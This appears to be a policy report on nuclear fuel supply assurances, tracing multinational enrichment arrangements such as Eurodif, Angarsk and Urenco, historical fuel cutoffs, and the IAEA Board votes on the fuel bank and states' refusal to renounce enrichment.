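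Russia has since used its licensing power against a much larger customer. World Nuclear News' *Russia 'ready to keep supplying enriched uranium to USA'* describes how Russia banned exports of enriched uranium to the United States, except under one-off licences, after the United States legislated against importing it from Russia. The United States was never a member of the Angarsk centre, but the centre's founding agreement would not prevent Russia from treating a member the same way.

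The war made Ukraine's membership useless. In February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre in which it had bought a stake, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*. TASS (2023) reported that in November Ukraine's nuclear power company, Energoatom, signed a contract with Urenco, an existing supplier, for enriched uranium until 2035. Having another seller protected Ukraine, while its shares at Angarsk did not help because the most likely cause of a cutoff was a dispute with the country that hosted the plant.

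### Urenco: partners who share the technology

Urenco's founders gave up much less. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges, and in March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo to pool the work. Each now has a Urenco plant on its territory. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, own the rest.

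The treaty leaves business decisions to Urenco's managers, who run the plants and compete for customers, and political decisions to a Joint Committee of the three governments. The committee decides on safeguards, secrecy, technology transfers, the sites of major plants and which countries are suitable customers. Sales outside the three countries need unanimous agreement, so a foreign buyer can lose its supply if any one government objects.

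The partnership took decades to integrate. The founders planned to build a single type of centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own, and in 1974 they agreed to carry on separately and compare results. They also abandoned equal investment in every plant, and at one stage each plant was 90% in national ownership. Urenco did not reorganise as one international business until 1993, with plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany.

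That division of labour discourages a founder from leaving, though the treaty allows withdrawal on a year's notice. The IAEA experts thought that a departing country could keep its existing plant running, but would find it difficult and expensive to make new centrifuges or restart research. Its partners could make it hard to replace the machines, but could not cut off its present supply of enriched uranium.

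The risk of sharing technology became clear early on. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at a Dutch laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he was given German centrifuge documents to translate into Dutch and spent time at the Almelo site. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used them to build the centrifuges that produced its first HEU for weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

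The Joint Committee controlled transfers of technology, but that did not stop Khan, because no government had asked to transfer anything. He had access because partners who share designs also have to translate and discuss them, and they hire contractors to help. A national programme can leak too, but pooling the work gave a Dutch subcontractor's employee access to German secrets. The damage had limits. Thirty years later, the IAEA's experts judged that documents on early centrifuges had become fairly easy to obtain, but that advanced designs had not, and that nobody could reproduce twenty years of development experience in a few years.

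Shared control also bound the partners unequally. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether the partners could refuse. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but it does not mention submarine fuel. Britain could also build a separate military plant, because the treaty reserves only commercial enrichment for the partnership.

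According to the panel, the intergovernmental committees have no explicit power to deny centrifuges to Britain. To block the supply, the partners would have to act as shareholders and tell their representatives at the company that makes the machines how to vote. The Dutch foreign minister seemed reluctant to try, and told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. So the treaty lets Britain, which has nuclear weapons, use the shared technology in ways forbidden to Germany and the Netherlands.

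### Black-box supply

Urenco later put centrifuges in other countries without sharing their designs, under an arrangement called black-box supply. The manufacturer delivers and installs finished machines. The plant's operator feeds in uranium hexafluoride, draws out enriched uranium and monitors the process, but may not open the centrifuges or learn how to make them.

The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) makes the centrifuges and holds the know-how for designing and building them. Urenco owned all of this technology until 2006, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). France's diffusion plant was ageing and it wanted Urenco's centrifuges, so in 2005 it signed the Treaty of Cardiff with the three Urenco governments. The French company Areva, since succeeded by Orano, bought half of ETC and ordered centrifuges for a new plant, Georges Besse II.

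France therefore has an enrichment plant at home, all of the plant's output and half the votes at the centrifuge manufacturer, but Orano's plant operators do not get the centrifuge designs. The Treaty of Cardiff also guarantees a supply of centrifuges for civilian use, which matters because a customer that cannot make its own will eventually need new ones. In return, France may not use plants with this technology to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

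The American arrangement gives the host country less control. Urenco owns the plant in New Mexico, and the US government has no seat on the Joint Committee. According to Urenco, a separate treaty signed in Washington in July 1992 let it bring classified information into the country on the same conditions as at Almelo. American power companies can buy the enriched uranium, but the United States cannot simply copy the machines for military use. It has hired an American company, BWXT, to build a pilot plant for military enrichment.

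Sealing a centrifuge protects its design but doesn't control how the host uses it. A host that expelled the supplier would still have thousands of working centrifuges and could soon use them to make HEU. Black-box supply is therefore much better at preventing a second, secret plant than at preventing misuse of the first. Misuse was a small worry in France and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, but it would be a much larger one in a country without them.

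### Who could still stop deliveries

The table compares what each arrangement gives a participating state.

| Participant | Share | Output | Vote | Technology | Who could stop deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif's foreign partners | Yes | In proportion to investment | On broad decisions | No | France |
| Angarsk's foreign members | 10% each | 60,000 SWU a year each | Minority vote; consent to new members | No | Russia |
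| Urenco's founders | A third each, Germany's through utilities | From a plant at home | Yes | Yes | No partner acting alone, while the home plant runs |
| France, with Urenco's centrifuges | Half of the manufacturer | All of its plant's output | Yes, at the manufacturer | Sealed machines | Nobody abroad for fuel; the manufacturer for new machines |
| United States, with Urenco's plant | No | American companies buy it | No | Sealed machines | Urenco for fuel, within American law; the manufacturer for new machines |

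Shares and votes in an enrichment plant did little to protect anyone from a cutoff. The plant's location mattered most, followed by who could replace its machines. A country with centrifuges on its own soil can keep making fuel during a dispute, at least until they wear out. But the supplier states want most other countries to do without their own plants.

The IAEA experts recommended Urenco's model for partners that had already developed their own technology and Eurodif's for those that had not. This is sensible advice for containing enrichment, but it gives countries with no enrichment of their own, which these schemes most need to persuade, the model in which the host can still cut off the supply.

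## How reliable were nuclear fuel suppliers?

Since the 1970s, suppliers of reactor fuel have refused orders, changed the terms of old agreements and withheld shipments. Buyers remembered this even though almost no power station ran short of fuel. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy, distinguish two worries that help explain why. A buyer may fear that fuel it has already ordered won't arrive, or that it won't be able to sign a contract for later years on acceptable terms and have the supplier honour it as written. Most of the trouble in the 1970s was over contracts.

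### The United States stops taking orders

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. It sold through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency with three gaseous-diffusion plants. From September 1973 the AEC accepted only long-term contracts. A power company had to sign eight years before the first delivery and commit to at least ten years' supply. Companies that wanted deliveries to begin between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign.

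The deadline produced a rush. At the end of May the AEC's Brussels office expected European requests for seven reactors, and a month later the AEC had requests for 33. It had anticipated the problem and stopped signing contracts on 9 June. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, signed and pending contracts at the end of June covered reactors with a capacity of 364,000 megawatts. The AEC could supply at most about 320,000, and under its rules it could not sell more than it could make. On 6 August it announced that it would deal with the requests already pending and take no more long-term orders.

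The government could have built another plant, but since 1971 its policy had been to leave that to private industry, and no company had firmly committed to building one.

All 15 pending American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones got ordinary contracts. The AEC offered the other 45 conditional contracts, which would take effect only if US regulators allowed American reactors to reuse plutonium from spent fuel. Reusing plutonium would have freed some enrichment capacity for export. These customers' fuel therefore depended on an American environmental and safety ruling unrelated to their own conduct. On the day of the offer, President Nixon promised that the United States would supply them in any event, but he resigned three days later. Neff and Jacoby report that customers signed 27 of the conditional contracts and had ended 25 of them by the end of 1977, some because they had taken over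 another buyer's ordinary contract.

Politics also affected who got fuel. While signing was suspended, the AEC made an exception for two reactors in Iran and one each in Egypt and Israel, because Nixon had promised those countries contracts. These contracts were provisional and would lapse unless each government concluded a new nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington. The AEC also departed from its first-come, first-served rule, which would have given ordinary contracts to 25 of Japan's 27 requests but to only one of Western Europe's 33, so officials moved six of Japan's contracts to other customers.

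The United States did not offer new contracts until the summer of 1978, after a gap of about four years, though a letter from the Department of Energy (1979) gives it as five. The shortage had existed mostly on paper. William Voigt, who ran the government's enrichment business, agreed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979) that it had been clear customers could not take the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. In 1975 the government had let them postpone or cancel without penalty.

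### Brazil turns to West Germany

In June 1975 Brazil signed a contract with West Germany for up to eight power reactors, an industrial enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. American officials blamed their own government's decision to stop taking new enrichment orders. Shortly before the signing, Elliott told the White House in *Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff* that the Brazilians "no longer view us as a reliable nuclear partner". In May 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote that American credibility "sank precipitously" when the country stopped taking orders. His memorandum, in which he valued the reactors and equipment at $4 billion, is attached to Cannon's *Expansion of the Production of Enriched Uranium* (1975), a decision paper for President Ford.

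Both men were arguing for a quick decision on new enrichment capacity, so they had reason to stress the damage. Brazil also had another reason to choose West Germany, which was offering enrichment and reprocessing plants that the United States refused to export. Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, according to Neff and Jacoby, maintained that its safeguards agreement left it free to acquire "nuclear devices" later. If the United States had still been accepting enrichment orders, it might have kept some of the reactor business, but it would not have supplied Brazil with an enrichment plant.

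The United States had offered Britain's electricity board two conditional contracts, but the board bought from the Soviet Union instead. A British diplomat told the State Department that this was "dirty commercial business", since the Soviets were offering firm contracts at attractive prices and the Americans were not.

### New conditions on old agreements

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act made comprehensive safeguards, then usually called full-scope, a general condition of American fuel exports. Customers also needed American consent before reprocessing the fuel or passing it to another country. The act applied to existing customers too, so the administration had to renegotiate their agreements.

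NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported at the time that the European Community had about a month to agree to talks or face a possible embargo. Voigt recalled that the dispute held up some shipments for three or four months. In 1979 German power companies began cancelling American contracts. The company behind the Philippsburg-2 reactor told the Energy Department that it had no complaint about the department's performance but doubted that export licences would be issued on time.

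By July 1979 the department had lost contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one, together worth about $1 billion. Voigt put the European suppliers' prices at $20 to $30 per SWU above the American price of $88.65, so the customers who switched were paying perhaps a quarter to a third more. They paid some of that premium for security of supply. But Voigt also accepted that the West German government had pressed its power companies to buy from Urenco, and some of the lost contracts were for reactors that had been cancelled or delayed.

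India had much more trouble getting fuel. Under a 1963 agreement running to 1993, the United States supplied enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and in May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license the shipments it had applied for in September 1978 and August 1979. President Carter overrode the commission in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter 1980), arguing that the applications fell within the act's grace period. He also warned that India could treat a refusal as a breach, which would release it from its promise not to reprocess the American fuel it already had.

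A supplier's controls over fuel it has already delivered may depend on its keeping its own side of the agreement. Cutting off supply can therefore weaken the safeguards it is meant to strengthen, which was a good argument for supplying the fuel.

Congress nearly stopped the shipments anyway. Both chambers had to object to block the sale. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the House voted 298 to 98 against the shipments, but the Senate let them through by 48 to 46. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later told parliament that only one of the two shipments had arrived (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). He said that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963.

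Making an exception for India also drew criticism abroad. The CIA's *Selected International Reaction to President Carter's Decision to Ship Uranium to India* (1980) reported that Argentine officials had complained of discrimination and that Pakistan's press had denounced the decision.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier under the 1963 terms, and India agreed. France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, which India rejected, prolonging the talks. France eventually supplied the plant, followed by China and later Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International. RFE/RL (2006) reported that Russia stopped in 2004 under pressure from the other nuclear exporters and resumed in 2006 under an exception for supplies needed to prevent a potential atomic hazard.

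Canada had imposed new conditions on old contracts before the United States did. In December 1974 it called for stricter safeguards on its uranium and gave customers a year to agree, later extended to two. It then stopped deliveries to the European Community, Japan and Switzerland, which had not accepted. The difficulty for the Community was France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could receive Canadian uranium from any other member. The embargo therefore also hit West Germany, which had signed the treaty. A February 1977 newspaper report, *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*, said the Germans needed deliveries by a deadline so they could send the uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment.

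The embargo lasted about a year. By then it had tied up more than $300 million in contracts, and Canada's uranium industry was pressing for a settlement. In the interim agreement, Canada accepted consultation instead of a veto over reprocessing, and the Europeans agreed not to pass Canadian uranium to France. Japan accepted Canadian approval rights in its own agreement. Neff and Jacoby say Canadian officials had checked beforehand that the embargo would not affect electricity supplies.

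### What Iran lost after 1979

Iran lost nuclear suppliers after the 1979 revolution for several reasons, and it was responsible for some of them. The United States stopped supplying highly enriched fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which it had sold to the Shah's government, because of its political break with the new government. The West German company Kraftwerk Union stopped building the Bushehr power station in July 1979, but according to PBS's *Iran Primer Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010), this was because Iran had missed payments.

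The Shah had also lent $1 billion toward the Eurodif enrichment plant in France, which would have let Iran buy 10% of the output, and had paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The Arms Control Association says that Iran's new government cancelled the arrangement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was initially not interested in nuclear power. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, but Iran was the first to withdraw.

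Iran found a new supplier for the research reactor in 1987, when Argentina agreed to provide a new core for $5.5 million. Argentina converted the reactor to low-enriched uranium and later delivered 115.8 kg of it, according to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*. By 2009 that fuel was running out.

### Would a fuel bank have helped?

The Kazakh bank did not exist during most of these disputes, but its current rules can be applied to them. It sells LEU for power reactors to states with comprehensive safeguards when their supply is disrupted for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial and no one else will sell to them.

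| Interruption | Main cause | Would the bank's rules have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| US order books closed, 1974–78 | Capacity and the policy of leaving new plants to industry | No: buyers lost future contracts, and the cause was largely commercial |
| Licence delays for Europe, from 1978 | Non-proliferation | Probably not: other enrichers were available |
| Tarapur, from 1980 | Non-proliferation | No: India lacked comprehensive safeguards |
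| Canadian embargo, 1977 | Non-proliferation | Probably not: customers still had stocks and other sellers |
| Tehran Research Reactor, from 1979 | Political | No: it is not a power reactor |
| Iran's Eurodif contract, 1979 | Iran's own cancellation | No |

None of these cases clearly qualifies. A bank releases fuel during an interruption, while most of the buyers had lost confidence in future contracts.

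Purely commercial failures would not qualify either. In September 1975 the American reactor maker Westinghouse declined to deliver uranium it had promised to power companies but had not secured from producers. Uranium prices had doubled in 1974 and doubled again in 1975. Nearly all the customers were American, but the scramble for replacement supplies showed that a contract with a large private company could fail without any government interfering.

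Even so, Neff and Jacoby wrote in early 1979 that the upheavals had not interrupted nuclear electricity generation anywhere. Fuel passes through several plants over nearly two years before it reaches a reactor, and power companies and governments held large stocks. Most of the main nuclear countries could have run their reactors for three to six years without new uranium. A loss of enrichment would have affected them sooner, but even that could have taken several years. Buyers therefore had much more time to negotiate or find another seller than gas and oil customers usually have.

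Tarapur is the main exception. World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* reports that Tarapur's reactors ran at only half power for many months because India could not buy uranium abroad. The shortage eased after exporters lifted their restrictions on India in 2008.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Fuel Assurance* (2008), the security analyst Andrew Grotto objected to American experts who said there had never been a real fuel-supply problem. He was right, because an unreliable supplier can harm a power company that must commit years ahead, even if its reactor never shuts down. But the record does not show that suppliers routinely left reactors without fuel.

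### Did cutoffs drive states to enrich?

Europe's enrichment ventures began before the American order books closed, though the European plants are often cited as a response to the closure. Urenco's founders signed their treaty in 1970, and Eurodif followed in 1972. In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office was already reporting little European interest in American contracts, partly because buyers expected to use the new European plants. European governments and companies disliked depending on an American monopoly, which they also thought put their reactor makers at a disadvantage. The closure probably helped both ventures by sending them customers, and Neff and Jacoby think it sped up the commitments.

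Brazil is a better example of unreliable supply helping push a country towards enrichment. American unreliability was at least one reason for its deal with Germany, which included an enrichment plant, but Brazil also wanted technology that no fuel contract would have provided. Pakistan's centrifuge programme began with stolen designs and produced material for weapons, so a loss of reactor fuel does not explain it.

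Iran had good reason to distrust fuel suppliers, but it kept enriching uranium even after Russia agreed in 2005 to supply Bushehr and take back the used fuel. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* describes that agreement as removing any justification for enriching at home. This conclusion is too strong, because a contract with one supplier still leaves a risk, but Iran's continued enrichment fits the mixture of motives that Holdren suggested.

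Buyers with an unreliable supplier more often found another one. Britain turned to the Soviet Union, German power companies to Urenco, and India to France. Past cutoffs gave governments a respectable argument for enrichment and may have influenced a few decisions, but they seldom explain an enrichment programme by themselves.

### Dependence on Russia since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it is the buyers who have tried to end the trade. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from August 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027 for power companies with no viable alternative, S&P Global (2024) reported. Centrus, the main American buyer, quickly got a waiver for deliveries in 2024 and 2025. The Energy Department said it wanted to avoid disrupting reactors, according to *Centrus gets waiver on uranium imports from Russia* (2024).

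Russia has required licences for uranium exports to the United States since November 2024, but the trade has continued. OSW's *Russia continues to export uranium to United States* (2025) found that the Russian exporter Tenex had obtained a licence and made deliveries in the first quarter of 2025. American buyers took nearly half of Russia's enriched uranium exports, and The Moscow Times (2025) argued that the Kremlin and Rosatom wanted to keep their reputation as reliable suppliers.

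The trade in Russian enrichment was still large in 2026. American reactor operators bought 26% of their enrichment services from Russia in 2025, according to official figures in Marlin's *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). S&P Global reported in June that deliveries of Russian enrichment to the European Union rose from 2.45 million SWU in 2024 to 2.735 million in the latest annual figures, although Russia's market share fell. The American waivers end on 1 January 2028, and Langford, writing in the mining trade press, expects replacement capacity to take longer. Centrus has also warned of a supply gap, though it would benefit from public support for new American plants.

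So far, the American and Russian governments have both restricted the trade but let much of it continue. Russia wants the revenue, and American power companies need the fuel. This mutual dependence has protected American reactors better than any formal supply promise. A country with one or two reactors would have little such protection, because a large supplier could easily do without its orders.

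## Why did many states refuse to renounce enrichment, and why did some agree?

In November 2009 eight of the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board voted against the Russian fuel reserve at Angarsk, although it would have cost them almost nothing and did not require any state to give up enrichment. Twenty-three voted for it and three abstained. On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The Board normally decides by consensus and keeps its tallies private, so the country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* comes from diplomats and press reports. These are the governments that did not vote for both schemes while they sat on the Board.

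| Governments | Angarsk reserve, 2009 | IAEA bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Against | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Against | Did not vote |
| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | Against | No longer on the Board |
| India, Kenya | Abstained | For |
| Turkey | Abstained | No longer on the Board |
| Azerbaijan | Absent | For |
| Ecuador, Tunisia | Not yet on the Board | Abstained |

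### What changed between the votes

Opinion shifted less than the vote totals suggest. Three of the eight opponents had left the Board by the second vote, and none of the other five voted for the bank. New members cast nine votes in favour, but seven earlier supporters had left, so changes in membership accounted for only two of the five additional votes. The other three came from India, Kenya and Azerbaijan, and Azerbaijan had already said it would have voted for the Angarsk reserve had it been present.

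India said it wanted to join such schemes as a supplier, and it was not eligible to buy fuel from the bank. A US official interpreted the vote as a sign of closer nuclear ties between India and the United States, which had been negotiating since 2005 to lift restrictions on trade with India.

Some of the opposition in 2009 was about procedure. Russia had pressed for a vote with American support, and some governments felt they had been told to say yes or no without time to discuss the plan. Corey Hinderstein of NTI made this point to Horner in *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement* and said the bank's supporters were now holding "real consultations". A European diplomat doubted that more talks would change any country's position. The consultations may have helped turn votes against the bank into abstentions, but they did not turn any into support.

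The supporters also stopped waiting for everyone to agree. NTI's offer had a deadline, and the other donors might not have kept their money available indefinitely. Hibbs (2010) added in *IAEA Meets on Iran, Syria, and Nuclear Fuel Bank* that Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's new Director General, had fragile support on the Board, so a later vote might have gone worse.

The wording on enrichment rights became firmer over time. The 2009 resolution on Angarsk had already promised that the reserve would not affect any state's rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An IAEA paper of January 2010 said that states' rights, including the right to build or expand their own fuel production, "should remain intact". By November, the bank's plan had changed "should" to "shall" and added that eligibility would have no impact on a state's right to develop its own fuel cycle. This gave doubtful governments a reason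 to stop opposing the bank, but few of them went on to support it.

In March 2011 the IAEA Board approved Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance with eight abstentions. According to Yudin, the abstainers were the six countries that had abstained on the fuel bank, plus Peru and Singapore, which had voted for the bank. He also points out that the IAEA's statute gives Board seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A large majority on the Board is therefore weaker evidence of what fuel customers thought than the same majority among all IAEA members would be.

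### The right to enrich

Argentina spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, at the Board's June 2009 meeting. Its statement and a March 2009 talk by Leslie Gumbi, South Africa's ambassador to the IAEA, are among the fullest accounts of the objections. Yudin reprints both.

States that refused to renounce enrichment began by citing the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The right covers research, production and use without discrimination, and the article also entitles parties to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Many governments read the right as including enrichment, since the treaty makes no exception for it.

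The usual reply is that the right depends on a state using nuclear energy peacefully and complying with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. A state may also choose not to exercise the right, and its right to build a plant doesn't oblige any particular company to sell it the machines. The first two points are sound, but they don't justify a rule that only some parties may enrich. IAEA experts recognised in 2005 that a binding ban on national plants would change the treaty, which implies that Article IV currently allows them.

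This makes Article IV a good objection to President Bush's 2004 proposal but a poor one to the bank, which didn't limit states' rights under the article. The Group of 77 went further and said that a supply scheme should not be designed to discourage states from developing their own fuel cycle. The bank's main sponsors did intend it to discourage enrichment, but offering a state a cheaper alternative doesn't take away its right to refuse.

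### Suppliers, customers and the weapon states

The treaty already treats the weapon states differently from the rest, and many governments feared that fuel schemes would add a second division, between states that enrich and states that must buy from them. Bush's proposal would have created that division, and even some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group opposed it. Early language from the US Global Nuclear Energy Partnership also distinguished "fuel cycle states" from "reactor states".

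Gumbi objected to any presumption that advanced technology is safe in some countries' hands but not in others'. Hinderstein answered that acquiring enrichment does not show bad intentions, but a later government could misuse the plant, and each new owner is another possible source of exports or leaks. This is a good argument for fewer plants, but it also applies to the present owners, because their governments can change too and Urenco's technology had already leaked to Pakistan.

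It would be fairer to put every enrichment plant, old and new, under international ownership. Yudin favours this, but acknowledges that no country with the technology has shown any willingness to seriously discuss converting its own plants. Applying the rule only to new plants would avoid having to buy out existing shareholders, but it would leave today's owners with an advantage that others could never obtain. As long as the suppliers keep their national plants, they cannot convincingly answer the charge of unequal treatment.

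Gumbi argued that progress on the nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate toward disarmament would directly affect talks about fuel. If the purpose was to stop proliferation, he said, governments should also strengthen the obligation to disarm, because "you cannot proliferate what you do not have".

Supporters of shared enrichment can reply that more national plants would make disarmament harder. A country with a plant could make bomb material quickly, and the weapon states would be less willing to give up their arsenals if many others could do that. This gives countries a reason to want a general limit on enrichment, but it doesn't oblige them to accept the limit first. A government could reasonably refuse a permanent concession while the weapon states make no comparable one, even though building its own plant would not shrink any existing arsenal.

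### Who would decide that a state deserved fuel?

The Group of 77 also doubted that the promise would work for a customer in political trouble. A government that cut off supplies could claim that its reasons were commercial or technical, and the bank covers neither. It could then try to block help at the IAEA. The Director General can approve a request without a vote of the Board, which partly addresses the risk of blocking. But somebody still has to decide why the supplier stopped, and the supplier has an interest in giving a reason that the bank does not cover.

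The group also objected to excluding states whose safeguards record was under consideration by the Board. It said that the IAEA had issued some reports in response to mere allegations and, in others, had asked states to do more than they were legally required to do. The final rules kept the exclusion.

Some exclusion is hard to avoid, because supplying a state that may be working on weapons would defeat the scheme's purpose. Iran was the obvious case in 2010. The IAEA was investigating evidence that Iran had done weapons-related research, which Iran denied while refusing to cooperate. Its representative, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that the bank would lead to "nuclear apartheid". After the vote he called it "a new problem", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News. Iran had little reason to value a bank that would not serve it, although it was excluded largely because of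 its own conduct.

Iran is not the only state with this problem. Any state in good standing today cannot know whether it still will be during a dispute in which it needs the fuel. Published criteria reduce this uncertainty, but they can't remove it while a majority of other governments can question the state's compliance with safeguards.

### Profit, pride and a weapons option

Some countries mine uranium and would prefer to sell it enriched. Hibbs reports that developing countries feared the bank could stop them from earning the extra money. South Africa's minerals minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned in 2006 against creating "another kind of cartel". Gumbi quoted a version of the complaint: if enrichment is profitable, why should a few countries keep the business to themselves, and if it isn't, why are they so keen to keep it?

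Yudin replies that a newcomer would start decades behind in centrifuge technology and probably could not compete with the established sellers. This is a good reason to doubt that a new exporter would make money, but a weaker reason for a country not to build a small plant for its own reactors. Fuel accounts for only a few percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so paying much more than the market price for enrichment would barely raise the price of power.

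Bush's proposal also had an economic weakness. It promised customers fuel at a reasonable cost but limited the number of companies that could sell it, while buyers who want low prices and a secure supply would normally want more sellers.

National pride is harder to satisfy with a fuel contract. A government may want enrichment to show that its engineers can master a difficult technology, or because it dislikes being told that it cannot have what other countries have. A share in an international plant might help. But a share without access to the technology, as at Angarsk, offers little to a government that wants its own scientists to do the work.

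Governments seldom publicly admit the last motive, a wish to be able to make weapons later, and those that have it can cite the other objections instead. Yudin thinks fuel schemes would help expose such a government's intentions but would not change its mind. A state that turns down cheap, secure fuel has to give another reason for having its own enrichment plant. But pride, profit and distrust are all plausible reasons, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the state wants the option of making weapons.

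Among the opponents in 2009, Brazil and Pakistan had working enrichment plants, and Argentina and South Africa had enriched uranium in the past. South Africa had used some of it in bombs that it later dismantled. These governments were defending something they had done or might do again. This helps explain why an offer of emergency fuel did little to win them over, though it doesn't make their legal arguments wrong.

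### Why dropping the condition won votes and weakened the bargain

By 2009 most of the sponsors had stopped asking customers to renounce enrichment. In March 2009 the World Nuclear Association announced that it would remove the condition from its proposal. Only a plan by six supplier governments still stated the condition explicitly. In September Mohamed ElBaradei said that any scheme that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would never get started.

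Dropping the condition made the bank possible. India, Kenya and many of the new Board members probably would not have voted for a plan that required customers to give up a treaty right, and the abstainers would probably have voted against it. But the suppliers received nothing definite in return, because a customer can have the bank's insurance and still run an enrichment programme.

The Board could agree partly because its members wanted different things from the bank. A US State Department official told Horner that non-proliferation mattered most to the United States, while some other supporters saw the bank as an insurance policy. The bank met those supporters' aim if it covered them against a fuel cutoff, but it met the US aim only if some country decided not to build an enrichment plant it would otherwise have built.

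A voluntary offer is most attractive to countries that didn't plan to enrich, and countries determined to enrich can ignore it. It can therefore influence only undecided countries whose main reason for wanting a plant is distrust of suppliers. Yudin also expected the effect to be modest, because the fuel market already worked well for most buyers and countries without strong political ties to any supplier might not find the guarantee convincing.

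The bank could still weaken a government's public case for enrichment. In 2010, according to the Iran Times, a senior US official said the bank was unlikely to change Iran's programme but would undercut the argument that Iran could not rely on foreign fuel. This gain was limited because Iran could reply that the bank's rules excluded it.

### What the United Arab Emirates received

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further than the bank required. It adopted a policy against enrichment and reprocessing in 2008 and made it binding in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that took effect in December 2009. Americans often call these terms the "gold standard".

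In return, the UAE got access to American nuclear exports, which also made it easier to buy reactors from other countries, since many designs contain American technology. In the same month, a South Korean consortium won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah, all of which now supply electricity. In 2012 the UAE's nuclear company signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including Russian, French and American ones, so it didn't rely on one friendly government.

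The UAE gave up fairly little by promising not to enrich uranium. It had no enrichment plant, no uranium industry to protect and only a few planned reactors, so making its own fuel would have been expensive. The promise also reassured American politicians who knew that Khan's network had traded centrifuge parts through Dubai. The UAE's close security relationship with the United States probably made it easier to accept dependence on foreign suppliers.

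The UAE also wanted to improve other governments' opinion of the bank. Hamad Alkaabi, its ambassador to the IAEA, told NTI that some "mistrust" may have lingered from the early proposals that required states to renounce enrichment. His government hoped that support from a Middle Eastern country with a nuclear programme would help counter the suspicion that the bank was meant to take rights away.

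Under the American agreement, the UAE should also get terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on changing its own. It therefore accepted a limit on enrichment on the understanding that its neighbours would face a similar one.

Taiwan accepted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement with the United States that took effect in 2014. It too depended on Washington for much more than fuel. These cases suggest that some governments will renounce enrichment when they have no plant to close and the other side can offer reactors, trade and security. They are weaker evidence that a promise to supply fuel would be enough on its own.

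### Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea since 2025

Iran has repeatedly been willing to discuss international fuel schemes as long as it could host them. When the IAEA approved the fuel bank in 2010, Foreign Minister Manouchehr Mottaki said Iran would agree to it if the bank had a branch in Iran.

The same disagreement returned in 2025, when American negotiators proposed that a regional consortium enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours and that Iran end its national programme. Iranian officials were open to a consortium but wanted it to enrich uranium on Iranian soil and would not let it replace their national programme. On 4 June Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, rejected the American proposal. He argued that even a hundred reactors would be useless without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel and accept its conditions.

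A supply assurance is meant to answer this argument. Location mattered, as it had at Eurodif and Angarsk, because the host controlled deliveries. But a plant in Iran would also have left centrifuges there, and the United States was trying to prevent Iran from using them. It is hard to see how any ownership arrangement could have satisfied both governments.

Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month. A larger war began on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June giving them until 17 August to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the deadline.

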